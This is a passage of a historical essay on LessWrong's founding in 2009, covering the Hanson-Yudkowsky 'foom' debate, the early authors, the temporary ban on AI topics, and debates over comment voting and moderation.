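In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued publicly, on Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, a process nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky thought such a leap was a real danger. Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to make better tools until it can "take over the world", and asked what would persuade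 an investor to believe in it. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s led a team that built tools to help it build further tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why an AI should be different. Yudkowsky answered briefly that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

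The debate cannot have prompted the search for a new site. When Yudkowsky published *Whither OB?* on 17 November, he referred to the "long-awaited Disagreement" as something still to come. Only four of the 55 chapters in the book's main exchange predate that post, all of them by Hanson, and Yudkowsky's first contribution came 23 hours after it. The plan announced in January, after the debate, also joined the two sites more closely than the one proposed before it, so if the debate drove the two men apart, the effect did not show for at least another month.

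Their courtesy when they disagreed is also evidence against a quarrel. On 16 November Yudkowsky complained that Hanson had used the word "unfriendly" in a way that suggested "very little familiarity with my positions at all". Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence. Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on Hanson's list and proposed several more, and Hanson added many of them.

The debate may still have had some part in what followed. It filled a blog about human bias with dozens of posts about the future of machines, and Hanson later cited the drift of topics as part of the background to his decision to make the blog his own. The debate also helps explain why Yudkowsky wanted a temporary ban on the subject at LessWrong. He and Hanson debated it again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute published the collected exchange under both their names in 2013.

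## The first months and the early reception

When Yudkowsky asked in November 2008 what should become of Overcoming Bias, many of the readers who answered were happy with fewer posts. One was reading the archive more slowly than Yudkowsky was adding to it. Others said that one post a week, or even one a month, would be enough. The two authors had been worrying about a daily schedule that much of their audience could not keep up with.

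Readers also worried about weaker posts. One thought it better to freeze the blog at its height than to tarnish it. Another warned that community sites end up like Digg, where users voted on links, once they grow. A third had found that voting tended to produce groupthink and threads asking people to click if they disliked President Bush. The same worry appeared in what was apparently a parody, whose writer explained that the Bible cures bias, that a member who said so could count on all his friends' votes, and that such a member would therefore favour an open forum with voting.

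In January a reader asked how Yudkowsky would avoid "the downward drag of democracy". Yudkowsky pointed to Hacker News, a site for programmers that used votes and seemed to be doing fine. Someone replied that such sites stay good only while they are unpopular. That theory is hard to test, because its supporters can say that any healthy site is not popular enough yet.

Readers who wanted a forum were thinking about access. One complained that Overcoming Bias had only "the top guns", and that questions and ideas from everybody else disappeared on the second or third page of comments. It was unclear whether the others would write anything longer than a comment. One reader had ideas for posts but had never written them up, because being a "Serious Blogger" took too much time. This reader was briefly tempted by the idea of seven authors each writing once a week, but withdrew the offer in a second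 comment. A reply identifies the reader as Z. M. Davis. The January comment predicting that readers would not supply good posts also uses the phrase "Serious Blogger", so Davis probably wrote that as well.

### The first weeks

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong by asking readers how they had become rationalists. He posted the question, *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, on 25 February, the day before the test version appeared. Only administrators could publish posts at that stage, so everyone else needed something to discuss. By 1 March he had also asked readers for the most important thing they had learned, the most frequently useful thing, and what they would tell all their friends.

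The origin-story thread now has 414 comments and the thread for bugs and requests has 674, but these totals include years of later comments. In the spring Yudkowsky wrote in *Progress Report* that the most commented thread on the site had 314. It was *Closet survey #1*, in which a user called And asked what people believed that most others on the site did not. If that figure was right, at least 100 of the origin-story comments and 360 of the bug-thread comments came afterwards.

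Yudkowsky's first essays for the site included *Unteachable Excellence*, *Teaching the Unteachable* and *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself*, and Hanson added his two posts on rationality and its costs. The first essay by anyone else was Anna Salamon's *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, which compared doctors' hand-washing with habits that stop false beliefs from spreading. In the list of 2009 articles on LessWrong's old wiki, Salamon's essay and one by a user called badger come just before the notice of 5 March, so an administrator presumably gave both authors early access.

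Then the readers started posting. The seventh article after the notices of 5 March was by Yudkowsky, and its title was *Slow down a little... maybe?*

The wiki's list makes it possible to check the prediction that good writers would not come forward, or at least the part about writers. These are the authors of the first hundred articles after the notices:

| Author | Articles |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 22 |
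| Yvain | 18 |
| Johnicholas | 7 |
| PhilGoetz | 5 |
| Hanson | 1 |
| 28 others | 47 |

Thirty-one readers wrote 77 of the hundred articles. Overcoming Bias had needed a year to find eight people who would write ten posts each. Z_M_Davis wrote the twelfth article on the list, *It's the Same Five Dollars!*, and published two more before the end of April.

Yudkowsky wrote in his progress report that the pace exceeded his "fondest hopes". He concluded that having to submit posts to an editor had put people off far more than he had realised. Davis fits this explanation fairly well, since someone who won't promise an editor a weekly column may still write up an idea on a free evening.

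The same progress report gives totals of 12,428 comments and 113 articles, or about 110 comments per article. The article count may be unreliable, because the wiki lists more than 200 articles between 5 March and 23 April alone. A commenter mentions that Yudkowsky edited the report about a month after posting it, so the figure of 113 may be left over from the first version. He may also have counted only promoted posts.

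When Yudkowsky wrote his progress report, the highest-scoring article was *Cached Selves*, by Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, about how people's past words and actions shape what they later believe about themselves. Yudkowsky singled out Yvain, the pen name of the writer Scott Alexander, for "too many excellent posts to mention". One reader of the report still preferred Overcoming Bias, because finding work of the same quality on LessWrong meant sifting through "a lot of mediocre stuff". A site that published several articles a day could have both excellent posts and many mediocre ones, but readers in 2008 had said they did not want to do that sifting.

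### Two months without the Singularity

The Singularity was missing from all this activity because Yudkowsky had announced a two-month ban on the subject on 9 February. Besides his worry about people's enthusiasm for humbler work, he had given two reasons that directly concerned the new site. A forum for a general audience might become so narrow that it disappeared, and some subjects "tend to drive people crazy, even if there's truth behind them". He used quantum mechanics as his model case of such a subject.

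LessWrong's About page asked users to avoid mentioning the Singularity and artificial general intelligence (a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work) until the end of April 2009. The stated reason was "to prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". The page left out most of the February post's reasoning, including the warning that the subject might endanger people's sanity. This milder version was probably wiser for a page meant to welcome newcomers.

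Not everyone was pleased, since AI was the attraction for some readers. One of them, who had found Overcoming Bias only two months earlier, answered *...And Say No More Of It* with a howl and "Bring it back. Please!" In January, another had told Yudkowsky that he much preferred the posts on physics and AI theory to advice about calculating odds.

Users largely enforced the ban themselves. In the *Closet survey* thread, someone listed his unorthodox views about AI, including that the computer is a terrible metaphor for the brain and that logic will hardly matter to the final theory. Another user thanked him and declared the subject closed until May, because people could list disagreements about AI all day. A third had not known that the site had a schedule. Salamon suggested a sister site on the same software where people could discuss AI freely, and someone else proposed labels that would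 let each reader hide unwelcome topics.

A user asked whether the ban covered Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly and rewards those it expects to take only one of two boxes. The case was borderline because philosophers had discussed the puzzle for decades without involving AI, but on LessWrong the predictor was usually a superintelligence called Omega. In practice the puzzle was allowed. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, about a related problem, appeared in March, and several posts on Newcomb's problem itself followed in April.

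Users soon made a joke of the prohibition. According to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, they called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", after the villain of the Harry Potter books, and occasionally referred to SIAI as "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The institute was never a forbidden topic, and Salamon posted its call for volunteers and interns a few days before the ban ended.

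Judging by their titles, only a handful of the articles posted in May had anything to do with AI. The subject returned gradually over the summer, with posts such as *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* and *The Strangest Thing An AI Could Tell You*. But Yudkowsky's old posts had been moved from Overcoming Bias by the end of May, including his side of the debate with Hanson and much else about AI, so new readers who explored the archive would have found the topic there even when new posts didn't discuss it.

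### Threads and votes

The first visitors liked the site's design, but some had trouble using it. One called the design "awesome", especially compared with Reddit or Overcoming Bias, and could not find a pixel out of place. Another found the voting buttons confusing and preferred Reddit's plain arrows. One author thought his article had been published for three hours when it was still a draft, because drafts and published articles looked the same in his lists.

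Threaded comments caused longer-lasting trouble. Threading made a single exchange easy to read, but new replies could appear anywhere on a long page. One reader found this even harder to follow than the old blog and asked for a plain chronological list. Links to individual comments opened without the surrounding conversation.

Yudkowsky thought that threads and votes together had created "a completely different experience", in which readers would first see a highly intelligent comment, followed directly by the best reply to it. A reader addressed as Hal tested this on one of Yvain's posts and found that the top comment was recent and had one point and no replies. He had sorted by "Popular", and nobody in the discussion was sure what that setting did. Readers had to choose "Top" to get the order Yudkowsky described.

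A more serious objection was that comments might appear in the wrong order even when the sorting worked. In the bug thread, a user complained that people strongly tended to vote for comments they agreed with, which drove away visitors with other opinions. The user proposed two votes on each comment, one for its quality and one for agreement. A well-argued but unpopular comment could then rise to the top while readers could still register their disagreement. People might also discover that many others considered an argument for their own side weak.

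Users themselves gave evidence that votes were not independent. In a comment on Yudkowsky's notice of 5 March, Kaj Sotala admitted voting for a comment he found bland because its score was already high. He became much more careful about voting once karma gave people the right to publish. A few days later, Johnicholas explained in *Information cascades* that when voters copy earlier voters, a high total may reflect only a few independent judgements. Marcello responded by writing a Firefox extension that hid authors' names and scores.

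The predictions of groupthink had some truth, though how much is unclear. One critic wrote under the progress report that the first comment on a page was "just as likely to be runaway conformity". A defender replied that the community voted up well-argued disagreement and savaged only disagreement that was badly expressed. By the defender's account, however, badly expressed agreement got a weak upvote or no reaction, which means that dissenters had to write better than everyone else to escape punishment.

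The angriest complaint came from a user called Marshall, who said that people had "hounded" him out, and that Yudkowsky had told him he was not ready to comment and had asked everyone to vote him down for vagueness. Yudkowsky suspected Marshall of writing comments merely to collect karma. Marshall had deleted his account, and around 500 comments involving him seemed to have disappeared with it, so readers could not judge who was right.

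Yudkowsky seems to have accepted the main criticism, since a reply to him discusses a plan to test separate buttons for agreement and quality when programmers were available. Some users doubted that separate buttons would help. One had voted down a comment for its specious reasoning, but on reflection thought the real motive might have been disagreement. Another had voted for several comments whose conclusions he rejected, so at least some people could judge quality separately from agreement.

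### *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*

Yudkowsky was more worried about voters who held back. In April 2009, he argued in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins a community known for intelligent talk and comes to dominate the conversation because the regulars feel obliged to correct him, which makes the place a little less fun. Another fool joins, the two start talking to each other, and the members with the highest standards leave first because they have the best alternatives.

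Yudkowsky thought nobody stops this because of scruples about censorship that people learn at universities, where high fees and grades keep disruptive outsiders away and free speech does the members little harm. He also suspected that an old egalitarian instinct to keep any leader from becoming too powerful makes moderation look like a coup. He said he had seen rationalist communities die because they trusted their moderators too little.

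On LessWrong the readers were the moderators, so they had to trust themselves. If they wanted to vote down a comment that seemed poor, but hesitated in case they merely disliked its author or conclusion, he bet that it really was poor at least nine times out of ten. "You have the downvote", he concluded. "Use it or USENET." (Usenet was an early network of discussion groups that newcomers had overwhelmed.)

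The description of decline is persuasive, and it explains why waiting for certainty can destroy a community whose members are free to leave. The nine-in-ten figure is a guess. Voters who mistake disagreement for low quality would feel just as sure, as the users asking for two kinds of vote had pointed out. Yudkowsky also drew on communities that had failed from too little moderation and quickly dismissed the opposite danger, writing that a community with truly abusive moderators is probably not worth saving. Marshall, who had already left, called the policy a recipe for political correctness.

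The LessWrong team still linked to the essay in 2023, when it adjusted its moderation policy and when it wrote a guide for new users. A post on the EA Forum cited it as late as July 2026.

### Outside notice and later judgements

Outsiders showed more interest in Hanson and Yudkowsky than in the new site. In April 2009 Gelman had friendly words for Overcoming Bias rather than LessWrong, and Masse wrote about LessWrong mainly to tease Hanson. By the autumn Gelman was talking to Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads, a website for video conversations. Meanwhile, readers had begun to meet in person. A user called taw organised a gathering in London in April and announced two more by June.

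LessWrong's early readership is harder to establish. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* gives 52.2 million pageviews for the whole period. That averages roughly 550,000 a month, about twice what Yudkowsky had reported for Overcoming Bias in November 2008. But an average over almost eight years is weak evidence of traffic in the first spring, and the general decline began only in early 2012, so LessWrong could have started well below the old blog.

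Ten of the twenty most viewed posts came from Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias archive, including his story *Three Worlds Collide*. None of the other ten appears in the wiki's list of articles from 2009. Readers kept the site busy in its first months, but the posts that drew the most visitors in the long run were written before or after that period.

This partly supports the site team's 2019 account, *A Brief History of LessWrong*, which credits Yudkowsky's old essays with attracting a large community. The essays were not yet on LessWrong in March 2009, but most of the people who wrote its first hundred articles seem to have read them on the old blog. The new site let them publish articles themselves, and in the spring of 2009 Yudkowsky gave that as the reason for the rush.

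The EA Forum's account names only one of those early contributors, Scott Alexander. In *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), Alexander admitted missing the anniversary because he had remembered the start as 11 March, when it was closer to the 5th. He began the essay with a theory that once a new way of thinking has won, people forget that anyone could sensibly have thought otherwise, and that reading old authors reminds them. The comments of November 2008 can serve as a similar reminder. Several intelligent people who knew the blog well could not picture it without Yudkowsky and Hanson, yet four months later Alexander was writing almost as many posts as Yudkowsky.
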